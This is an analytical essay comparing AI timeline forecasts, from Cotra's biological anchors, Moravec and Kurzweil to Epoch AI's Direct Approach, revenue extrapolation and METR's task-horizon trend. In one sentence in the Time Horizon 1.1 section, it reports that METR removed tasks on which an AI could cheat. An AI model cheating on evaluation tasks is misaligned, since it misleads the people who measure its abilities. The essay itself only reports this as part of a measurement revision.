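GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Alexander estimates that compute must still grow by twelve orders of magnitude. That gives 10^35 FLOP, a little above the median requirement of the medium-horizon anchor. Growth of 3.6x a year adds 0.556 orders of magnitude annually, so it would take about 21.6 years to reach that level. Growth of 10.7x a year adds 1.029 and would take about 11.7 years.

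12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years

12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years

Counting from 2020, the arrival dates are about 2042 and 2032. With Crox's figure of 2.5x for the assumed rate, the wait is 30 years, so the arrival date is 2050.

These dates are illustrative and do not reproduce Cotra's calculation. The first is earlier than her median because growth in her model slows once spending and algorithmic progress reach their limits, and because her estimate of the requirement spans many orders of magnitude. The match between 2.5x growth and 2050 is mostly coincidence, since growth in her model is faster than 2.5x at first and slower later.

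### The cap on algorithmic progress

Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would put the measured rates into Cotra's model, keep her requirements and weights, and add no research feedback. The closest is Hadshar's 2023 rerun, which changed only the inputs and gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050. But it assumed that algorithmic progress halves the compute required every 1.3 to 2.3 years, which is still two to four times as long as the measured halving time.

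Hobbhahn's rerun gave a median of 2036, but he also changed assumptions other than the growth rates. He assumed that a transformative model needs about a third of the brain's FLOP per second, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's, and he cut the combined weight of the genome and evolution anchors from 20% to 4%. Epoch AI's similar model, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws and uses newer inputs, also gave 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

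The medium-horizon anchor allows a rough version of the missing test because, according to Alexander, keeping only this anchor barely changes the model's estimates. The anchor's median requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods, and Cotra let algorithmic progress reduce that by at most a factor of 1,000. The table shows when somebody could afford the median requirement under different rates, with and without that cap.

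| Algorithmic progress | Growth of raw compute | Cap of 1,000x | Median affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rate | Cotra's | kept | mid-2040s |
| 3.0x a year | Cotra's | kept | mid-2040s |
| 3.0x a year | Cotra's | removed | about 2032 |
| 3.0x a year | 3.6x a year | kept | about 2036 |
| 3.0x a year | 3.6x a year | removed | about 2031 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress does not change the arrival date. At Cotra's rate, algorithmic progress reaches its cap of 1,000x in 2040, a few years before the training run becomes affordable. At the measured rate it reaches the cap in 2026, but the training run still needs the same amount of raw compute. The cap probably also explains why Hadshar found that adjusting the tournament's rate of algorithmic progress made little difference to the result.

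In the fourth row, compute growing at 3.6x a year would reach the reduced requirement of 3 × 10^31 FLOP in 2035. Even at Cotra's corrected prices, that training run would cost about $500 billion. This exceeds her spending ceiling of 1% of GDP for that year, which delays the projected date by about a year.

Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current estimates. That is right if the correction also covers the cap on total algorithmic progress, and the evidence since 2020 gives some reason to remove that cap. At the measured rate of 3.0x a year, algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 100 in a little over four years, which is all the improvement Cotra allowed the lifetime and short-horizon anchors for the whole century. Researchers measured that rate on existing models, so the same gain may not carry over to a transformative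 one. There must also be some limit to training efficiency, but nobody knows what it is.

### Whether the correction vindicates the method

Alexander finds the model's history encouraging, arguing that the 2020 forecast, with two inputs corrected, gives a date that still looks valuable six years later. Part of his evidence is Crox's date of about 2030, but Crox used a model with research feedback and also cut the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. The case for the original model therefore depends on calculations like the one above.

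One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the correction does not fix the method. A chain of rough guesses can work well when each is off by a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses typically give a result within a factor of five. But a single guess with no connection to reality ruins the answer, and the defender thought the requirement was such a guess. Averaging several anchors helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but not if the process that produced them is unsound. The defender saw an anchor based almost entirely on the nervous systems of tiny worms as a sign of an unsound process.

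Alexander responds to doubts about the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out, leaving the plausible one in the middle. The critic is right that this does not show the middle anchor is correct. Measured growth rates test how fast effective compute rises, but they provide little evidence about how much transformative AI requires. At 10.7x a year, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP around 2025 without producing transformative AI. This is evidence against that anchor, but Cotra gave it only 5% of the weight. At the same rate, effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP around 2028.

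Cotra's horizon describes training, and it can be far shorter than the tasks a trained model can do. Language models learn mostly with a horizon of about a second but can complete tasks that take people hours. Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor already ruled out, but he bases this on the length of tasks AI systems can do. They can do most tasks that take people seconds and are now working through tasks that take hours.

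The two sides also disagree about whether a new paradigm has arrived. Alexander sees none since 2020. His critic points to models that use more computation when answering a question, which allowed rapid progress even though training compute grew much less between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between earlier generations. Cotra's model counts only training compute. A commenter accepted this point but still defended her, arguing that computation used on answers soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

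Another concern is that Cotra may have worked backward from a date that looked reasonable. If she had started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted another input to reach a similar date. Alexander doubts this, because the only suitable study left her little choice about the rate of algorithmic progress. But she did have choices about other inputs. Her 2022 update shortened the forecast by lowering the capability bar for transformative AI, the training horizon and the price of computation, rather than simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress.

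The requirement leaves the most room for judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed the tournament analysis, told Hadshar that replacing only Cotra's requirements with ones he found reasonable gave a median of about 2030. More extreme requirements could make the date arbitrarily late. Hadshar replied that the other inputs still matter a great deal to anyone who accepts Cotra's requirements, since the tournament's figures had moved the median by 40 years.

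Faster growth makes this disagreement less important. A requirement ten times as large delays the date by seven or eight years at Cotra's slowest rate, but by one year at 10.7x a year, for as long as growth continues at that pace. The median requirements of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude, so at that pace their dates are about seven years apart.

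## Simpler threshold forecasts from compute and revenue

Cotra spread the requirement for transformative AI over many orders of magnitude. Other forecasters chose one threshold and looked for the year in which a trend would cross it. If the true threshold is k times the assumed one, and the trend grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the date slips by

delay in years = log10(k) ÷ g

The oldest of these forecasts used slow trends in computer prices, so a tenfold error in the threshold moves their dates by several years. The same error moves the dates of recent forecasts by only about a year, because they use much faster trends in training compute or revenue.

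### Moravec and the retina

In the early 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec estimated the required speed at about 10^12 operations per second by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

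For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina instead. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives a later version of the calculation. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the whole brain takes 10^14 instructions per second. The 1988 figure was ten times lower because Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons rather than by volume, and neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

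| When Moravec wrote | Operations per second | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Crash programme costing a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer | about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s for the hardware, about 2038 for humanlike competence |
| 1999 | 10^14 | Humanlike robot | 2040 |

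The later of the two 1998 dates comes from *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), the preface to his next book, which allows forty years.

The threshold rests on the assumption that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation per unit of volume as the retina. Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as at the things it evolved for. The check is weak, because he would probably have found a tenth or a hundredth plausible too.

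The assumed price of the computer matters as much as the brain estimate. Moravec argued that nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person, so humanlike machines had to wait until their computers cost about $1,000. In *Mind Children*, he expected a machine capable of 10^13 operations per second to cost $10 million shortly before 2010 and only $1,000 by 2030. The choice between those prices moves the date by about 20 years, as much as a 10,000-fold error in the brain estimate would. In an exchange about the 1998 paper, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that if the median researcher's computer set the pace of progress, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers (Hanson and Moravec 1998).

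The growth rate is also uncertain. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that computer power at a given price doubled every year in the 1990s, and that a typical 1999 computer needed to become at least a million times more powerful. He expected that to take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at one doubling a year. His 30 to 40 years fit the slower pace of earlier decades, when power doubled every 18 to 24 months. At that pace, a threshold ten times higher adds five to seven years, and one a thousand times higher adds 15 to 20.

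### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher threshold and a faster trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that reproducing the function of every brain region takes 10^16 calculations per second. Simulating each neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19. He fitted a curve to the price of computing in the twentieth century, which can be written as

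log10(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale, because the doubling time had itself fallen. Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* gives it as three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966, and one year by the time of writing.

The curve reaches 10^16 calculations per second around 2023 and a threshold ten times higher three years later. The more detailed simulation needs a thousand times as much computation, which the curve reaches around 2031, less than nine years later. The book's main text assumes slower progress than the formula. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs a timeline in which $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second only in the early 2030s, while the formula gives 2026. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the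 Turing test by 2029, and the singularity, when machine intelligence would far exceed that of all humans, in 2045.

Kurzweil explained the curve with a feedback loop in which faster computers help people learn to build even faster ones. But he got the 2023 date by extending the trend in past prices, so the date does not depend on how good AI becomes at research.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made his forecast without a brain threshold, although he often appears alongside Moravec and Kurzweil. At the end of 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he extended the trend in the fastest supercomputers to about 10^18 operations per second by 2020. He concluded that computer power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. His most likely year for roughly human-level AI was 2025 and his mean was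 2028, with 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. He chose these dates by judgement, informed by neuroscience research on how the brain learns from rewards.

Legg's date depends on his guess that machine learning would find a substitute for the brain's cortex within about ten years, not on a threshold that could be multiplied by ten. In 2011 he gave 2028 as his median, and he has barely changed it since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he puts even odds on 2028 for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects AI that covers the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories, three to six years later.

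### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases its estimate on a measured property of language models instead of on the brain. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from the idea behind the Turing test, that if an expert judge cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the human. A model can also be competent without being indistinguishable from a person, as when a program plays excellent Go in a style nobody would mistake for a human's. The computation needed to become indistinguishable is therefore an upper bound on the computation needed to become competent.

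Scaling laws provide the link to training compute. A language model's loss L measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The law they use is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that remains however large the model grows, because text is partly unpredictable. The excess, L − E, is the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. A judge who wants 90% confidence therefore needs about

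tokens = s × 1.76 ÷ (L − E)

Here s is a slowdown factor that accounts for people noticing much less than an ideal judge would. Better models have a smaller excess loss, so judges need longer samples to detect them.

The threshold is the length of text over which the model's writing must pass as human. Barnett and Besiroglu chose scientific papers, reasoning that AI able to write papers indistinguishable from real ones would probably transform the economy. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the required length has an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000, and the slowdown has a median of 53. Epoch polled its own staff for both estimates. The middle values give a training requirement of roughly 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

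Small errors in those guesses have large effects. With the fitted constants, the excess loss falls only as about the 0.15 power of compute, so a model needs about three million times as much compute to pass as human over a text ten times as long. A tenfold error in the slowdown has the same effect. To measure the slowdown, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed having volunteers uncover text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure of its source.

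Epoch AI then lowered the probability of requirements near or below 10^25 FLOP, because the largest training run had reached that level without producing transformative AI. To allow for the estimate being an upper bound, it also moved every value two sevenths of the way towards 10^25, measured in orders of magnitude. This turns 5 × 10^34 into about 10^32. Barnett's own estimate, in the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, also centres on 10^32, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

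The rest is a threshold calculation with growth rates set outside the model. Epoch AI put the cost of the largest 2023 run at $61 million, which at its prices buys about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 6.6 orders of magnitude below the threshold, and spending, chips and algorithms together add about one order of magnitude a year. The resulting probability of transformative AI is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median is 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

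The late tail is long because spending cannot keep tripling. In the middle case, spending reaches its ceiling of about 0.14% of world output around 2030, and effective compute then grows at roughly half the earlier pace. Raising the requirement tenfold delays the median by about a year, and raising it a thousandfold delays it by about five years. The five-sevenths adjustment lowered the middle requirement by a factor of about 500, so without it the median would be four or five years later, around 2033 or 2034.

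The published median has moved much more than that, although the idea behind the threshold has stayed the same. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett's first post about the method, put the original median at about 2041. The version that Hadshar compared with the forecasting tournament gave 2036. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its assumed growth in spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, because it decided to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest. It also assumed faster algorithmic progress.

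Critics of the first post doubted the threshold. They argued that the scaling law describes internet text, that scientific writing may follow a different one, and that a paper may be much shorter than the chain of thought behind it. They also argued that most science requires experiments, which a model cannot learn to do from text alone. Barnett replied that the method estimates when a model can reason reliably over long stretches, and agreed that a large scientific or economic effect might not follow at once. He thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting, but that the alternatives were probably worse.

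### Aschenbrenner's count to 2027

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner based his forecast on the jump in ability from GPT-2 (2019), which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4 (2023), which he compared to a bright high-school student. He asked how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separated the two models, and when the field would add as many again.

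He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by about half an order of magnitude a year. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected two to three orders of magnitude from compute and one to three from algorithms, with a best guess of about five in total. He also expected improvements he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason at length, use tools and work on a task for days, which would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague. He concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was strikingly plausible by 2027.

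Aschenbrenner's 2027 date for an automated AI researcher does not depend on automated research, because it assumes that people continue to make algorithmic progress at the past rate. He then argued that millions of copies of such an AI could make a decade of algorithmic progress, about five more orders of magnitude, in a year or less. That would take AI from roughly human level in 2027 to far beyond it by about 2028. At the earlier pace of about one order of magnitude a year from compute and algorithms combined, the same gain would take five years, until about 2032. Research feedback therefore brings his date for superintelligence forward by about four years.

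The forecast's weak point is its assumption that a second jump of the same size would produce an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner inferred this from comparisons with schoolchildren, and no one has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a bright student from a working scientist. There is also no agreed figure for the gains from unhobbling. Fast growth limits how much an error in the threshold would change the date. At his best guess of five orders of magnitude in four years, a threshold ten times higher adds about ten months, and one a thousand times higher adds about two and a half years. The forecast is still unresolved, with a year to go. Anthropic says that in August 2026, AI did about a quarter of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision.

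### Extending revenue

A cruder method ignores compute and extends the income of AI companies. In late 2025, revenue at the frontier was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1x annually. The threshold is $100 trillion, most of the world's annual output, on the reasoning that AI able to do almost any job would earn most of the world's income. Getting there takes a 5,000-fold increase:

log(5,000) ÷ log(4.1) = 6.0 years

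That gives the end of 2031, so the arithmetic is right.

Revenue has since exceeded the trend. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion, compared with the roughly $48 billion implied by the trend. Starting from the higher figure brings the date forward by only about three months if growth continues at 4.1x a year, but the growth rate is uncertain. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 10x a year for several years. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 trillion in late 2029. The group expected a slowdown and assumed 5x to 7x, which gives mid-2030 to early 2031. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 47% higher than in the quarter before, equivalent to growth of 4.7x a year.

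The revenue threshold has little support. Every earlier technology sector that grew this fast levelled off long before it approached the size of the world economy. Competition could also push prices down so far that very capable AI earned only a modest share of income. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion would bring the date forward by 1.6 years at 4.1x growth, and lowering it to $100 billion would put the date in early 2027. The AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by relating revenue to a measure of AI capability and guessing what a leading company would earn when it first has an automated coder. But it acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

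### The right date for the wrong reason

The table compares the thresholds and shows how far each date moves if the true threshold is higher.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Delay if 10x higher | Delay if 1,000x higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1999 | 10^14 instructions per second | 2040 | 5 to 7 years | 15 to 20 years |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 | 2023 for hardware, 2029 for the Turing test | 3 years | 9 years |
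| Legg, 2009 | none | 2028 | – | – |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | about 10^32 FLOP of training | 2029 | 1 year | about 5 years |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 5 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 | 2027 | 0.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Revenue, 2025 | $100 trillion a year | end of 2031 | 1.6 years | 4.9 years |

Several of these dates fall at the early end of the range that forecasters now debate, but Kurzweil's case shows why the methods should not get credit for that. On his curve, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. At Epoch AI's price for that year, and with a chip lasting about three years, $1,000 bought roughly 4 × 10^12 operations per second, about 2,400 times fewer. Even at Cotra's lower price for 2025, the shortfall is about 250-fold. If his date for the Turing test holds up, cheap personal computers will not be the reason. Companies spent tens of millions of dollars or more on single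 training runs, which neither he nor Moravec anticipated. Both estimated how fast a machine must run to think like a person but left out the computation needed to train it.

Moravec's hardware forecast was more accurate. Grace (2015), at the research group AI Impacts, found that a billion operations per second cost about $3, close to the $1 he had projected. But his argument about $1,000 machines failed in the same way as Kurzweil's. People also remember the dates that could still come true. In the 1970s Moravec suggested that human-level machines were possible by the mid-1980s, and then by about 2000, but both dates passed. He reached later dates by raising his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold and by waiting for far cheaper machines.

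Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears. Legg reached 2028 without using a threshold, so his date doesn't support Moravec's or Kurzweil's brain estimates, and he was looking at the same growth in computing power as they were. In 2026 the AI Futures Project found that revenue, coding uplift and time horizons gave similar dates for the automated coder. The group considered this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

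## Extending the task-horizon trend to month-long tasks

METR's time horizon measures what AI systems can already do, so a forecaster can extend it without guessing how much compute or revenue powerful AI would require. The forecaster still has to choose a target, usually a software task that takes a person a month. If the latest measured pace continues, AI would succeed at about half of such tasks by spring 2027, well before the range of dates METR published in 2025.

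### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password, take seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. One of these, which takes just under an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a script that does it. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

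METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For the 2025 paper, people with little background on each task made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Contractors who tried to fix problems in METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, so an hour on METR's scale is closer to an hour of a capable newcomer's time than an insider's.

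METR then runs each AI system on the same tasks, currently six times per task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The constant k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 80%, is h ÷ 4^(1/k).

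*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These horizons give a k of about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed about 76% of the time on a task a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and about 26% on an eight-hour task.

A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can keep running. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long task also has to be one connected piece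 of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

### From a horizon to a date

METR plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale. If the points lie along a straight line, the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time. The date at which the line reaches a target is then

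date = start + doubling time × log2(target ÷ current horizon)

where the start is the release date of the model with the current horizon. The logarithm counts the doublings still to come.

METR defines a month as 167 working hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. Task lengths are measured in hours of human work, so using the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month would be a mistake. It would add 2.1 doublings before the trend reaches month-long tasks.

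If METR has overstated every horizon by a factor of ten, the target is 3.3 doublings further away, which adds almost two years if each doubling takes seven months and one year if it takes 3.6 months. An error in the doubling time matters more when the target is far off, because the formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings remaining. The formula assumes that each doubling is equally hard, although *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI.

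### The 2025 forecast

GPT-2, the leading model of 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes. That is 10.6 doublings in six years, or one every 6.8 months, close to the roughly seven months that Kwa and colleagues fitted to 13 models. The trend did not depend on the very short tasks, since the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 without them was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

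Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours is a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, this takes about four and a half years, so the central date is August 2029.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the trend would reach month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. To see how much the result depended on noise in the measurements, they applied 10,000 random perturbations to the data and calculated the date that each altered version implied. This tests whether a different sample of tasks or results would have changed the fitted trend, but not whether the trend will continue. The paper names future changes in the growth rate as a separate source of uncertainty.

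The paper noted that growth might already have sped up in 2024. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Seven and a half doublings at 135 days each would finish around the end of 2027, a year before METR's range begins.

### Time Horizon 1.1

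METR (2026) released a revised measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or an AI could cheat on them.

For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 days, or 4.3 months. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds up to seven months, but that estimate is partly based on the old results for the three earliest models.

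The line became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, so the change does not mean that AI progress sped up in January. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers the new suite better overall. The 95% interval for the new doubling time, 107 to 161 days, overlaps heavily with the old interval of 129 to 211 days.

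The best model in the January release, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, which is 5.0 doublings short of a month. At one doubling every 131 days from its release in November 2025, the horizon would reach a month in September 2027. The 95% interval for the model's horizon, 170 to 729 minutes, only moves that date between April 2027 and January 2028. The choice of which years to fit matters more. The rate since 2024 gives February 2027, and the seven-month rate gives October 2028.

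### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. By early 2026 the best models were passing most of the suite. With so few tasks that they usually failed, a handful of results on the longest ones could move the estimate by many hours. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR relied on estimates of how long the other 26 would take.

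The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how unstable the numbers had become. METR first gave the model a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours. On March 3 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and two days later Cotra (2026) gave the figure as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its ability. David Rein, a researcher at METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

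Claude Mythos Preview followed in spring 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to the chart on May 8, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

Going from a 16-hour task horizon to a month-long one (167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, month-long tasks come within reach in spring 2027, and at seven months per doubling, in spring 2028. If the starting horizon is 55 hours, the top of the interval, the faster rate gives October 2026, but that looks too early given the next round of measurements.

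### The November 2026 update

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. It adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models still do worse than people on the tasks that call for judgement.

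Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes both figures from the technology news site The Information. The one-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure. A working week is 40 hours on the scale that counts a month as 167 hours.

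The new doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on Time Horizon 1.1, had already found about that pace after January's revision. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure shows no slowdown so far.

The increase from 16 hours to 40 also fits, since it is 1.3 doublings in about five months, or 3.8 months per doubling. This is a rough check, because the 16-hour figure was a lower bound and came from a different set of tasks.

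Human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates, and errors in them could affect the forecast. Suppose people would finish the week-long tasks in 20 hours, while the times for one-hour tasks are right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour on the January suite, so the rise from there to GPT-6 Astra would be 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3. Over the same year and a half, that would lengthen the doubling time from 3.5 months to 4.3. The month-long target would also be one doubling further away. Together these changes would move the date from spring to autumn 2027.

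If METR's estimators were wrong by the same factor at every task length, the error would change how far current horizons are from one month, but not the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, likewise found the doubling time much more robust than the horizons.

### When the 50% horizon reaches a month

GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, with a task horizon of "about a working week", taken here as 40 hours. Reaching a month-long horizon of 167 hours would take 2.1 doublings. That is 7.4 months at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, which gives April 2027, or 14.4 months at the old pace, which gives November 2027. "About a working week" is imprecise. At the current pace, a starting horizon of 30 hours would give June 2027, and one of 50 hours would give March 2027. Counting from the publication of the update instead of September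 would add two months.

The table repeats the calculation from each of the models above. The middle rate is the one from Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 4.3 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 50 minutes | 7.6 | June 2027 | November 2027 | August 2029 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 5.0 | May 2027 | September 2027 | October 2028 |
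| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.8 | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3.4 | April 2027 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 40 hours | 2.1 | April 2027 | June 2027 | November 2027 |

If a growth rate describes the data well, the projected date should stay about the same regardless of which model the projection starts from. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, all five dates fall between March and June 2027. With a doubling time of seven months, the date in the last row is 21 months earlier than in the first, because each new model was further ahead of that trend than the one before.

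This is good evidence that a doubling time of 3.6 months describes 2025 and 2026 better than one of seven months, but weaker evidence about 2027. METR fitted the 3.6-month rate to models from this period, so some agreement is inevitable. The horizons also come from three versions of the task suite.

The choice of doubling rate now affects the forecast for month-long tasks much less than it did, because fewer doublings remain. In February 2025, the fastest and slowest rates in the table gave arrival dates 26 months apart. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's horizon, the dates are seven months apart. The rate matters more for longer tasks. A working year of 2,000 hours is another 3.6 doublings beyond a month, so AI would reach year-long tasks in about May 2028 at the current pace and in about December 2029 at seven months per doubling.

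### When the 80% horizon reaches a month

An AI that fails half the time is much less useful than one that fails a fifth of the time, so many forecasts use the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon follows a similar trend to the 50% horizon, but from a lower starting point. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon.

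If the two horizons grow at the same rate, the 80% date comes later by log2 of their ratio, measured in doublings. A ratio of five adds 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the current pace.

For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was much larger, about 14. METR's figures from February 2026, before the correction in March, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. In the logistic formula, a larger ratio means a smaller k, so success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. A model has a curve like this if it solves some very long tasks but still fails some short ones. Part of the difference may be noise in the results for the suite's longest tasks.

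Press accounts of the November update give no 80% horizon for GPT-6 Astra. Dividing its 40-hour horizon by five gives an estimate of 8 hours, and dividing by 14 gives a little under 3 hours.

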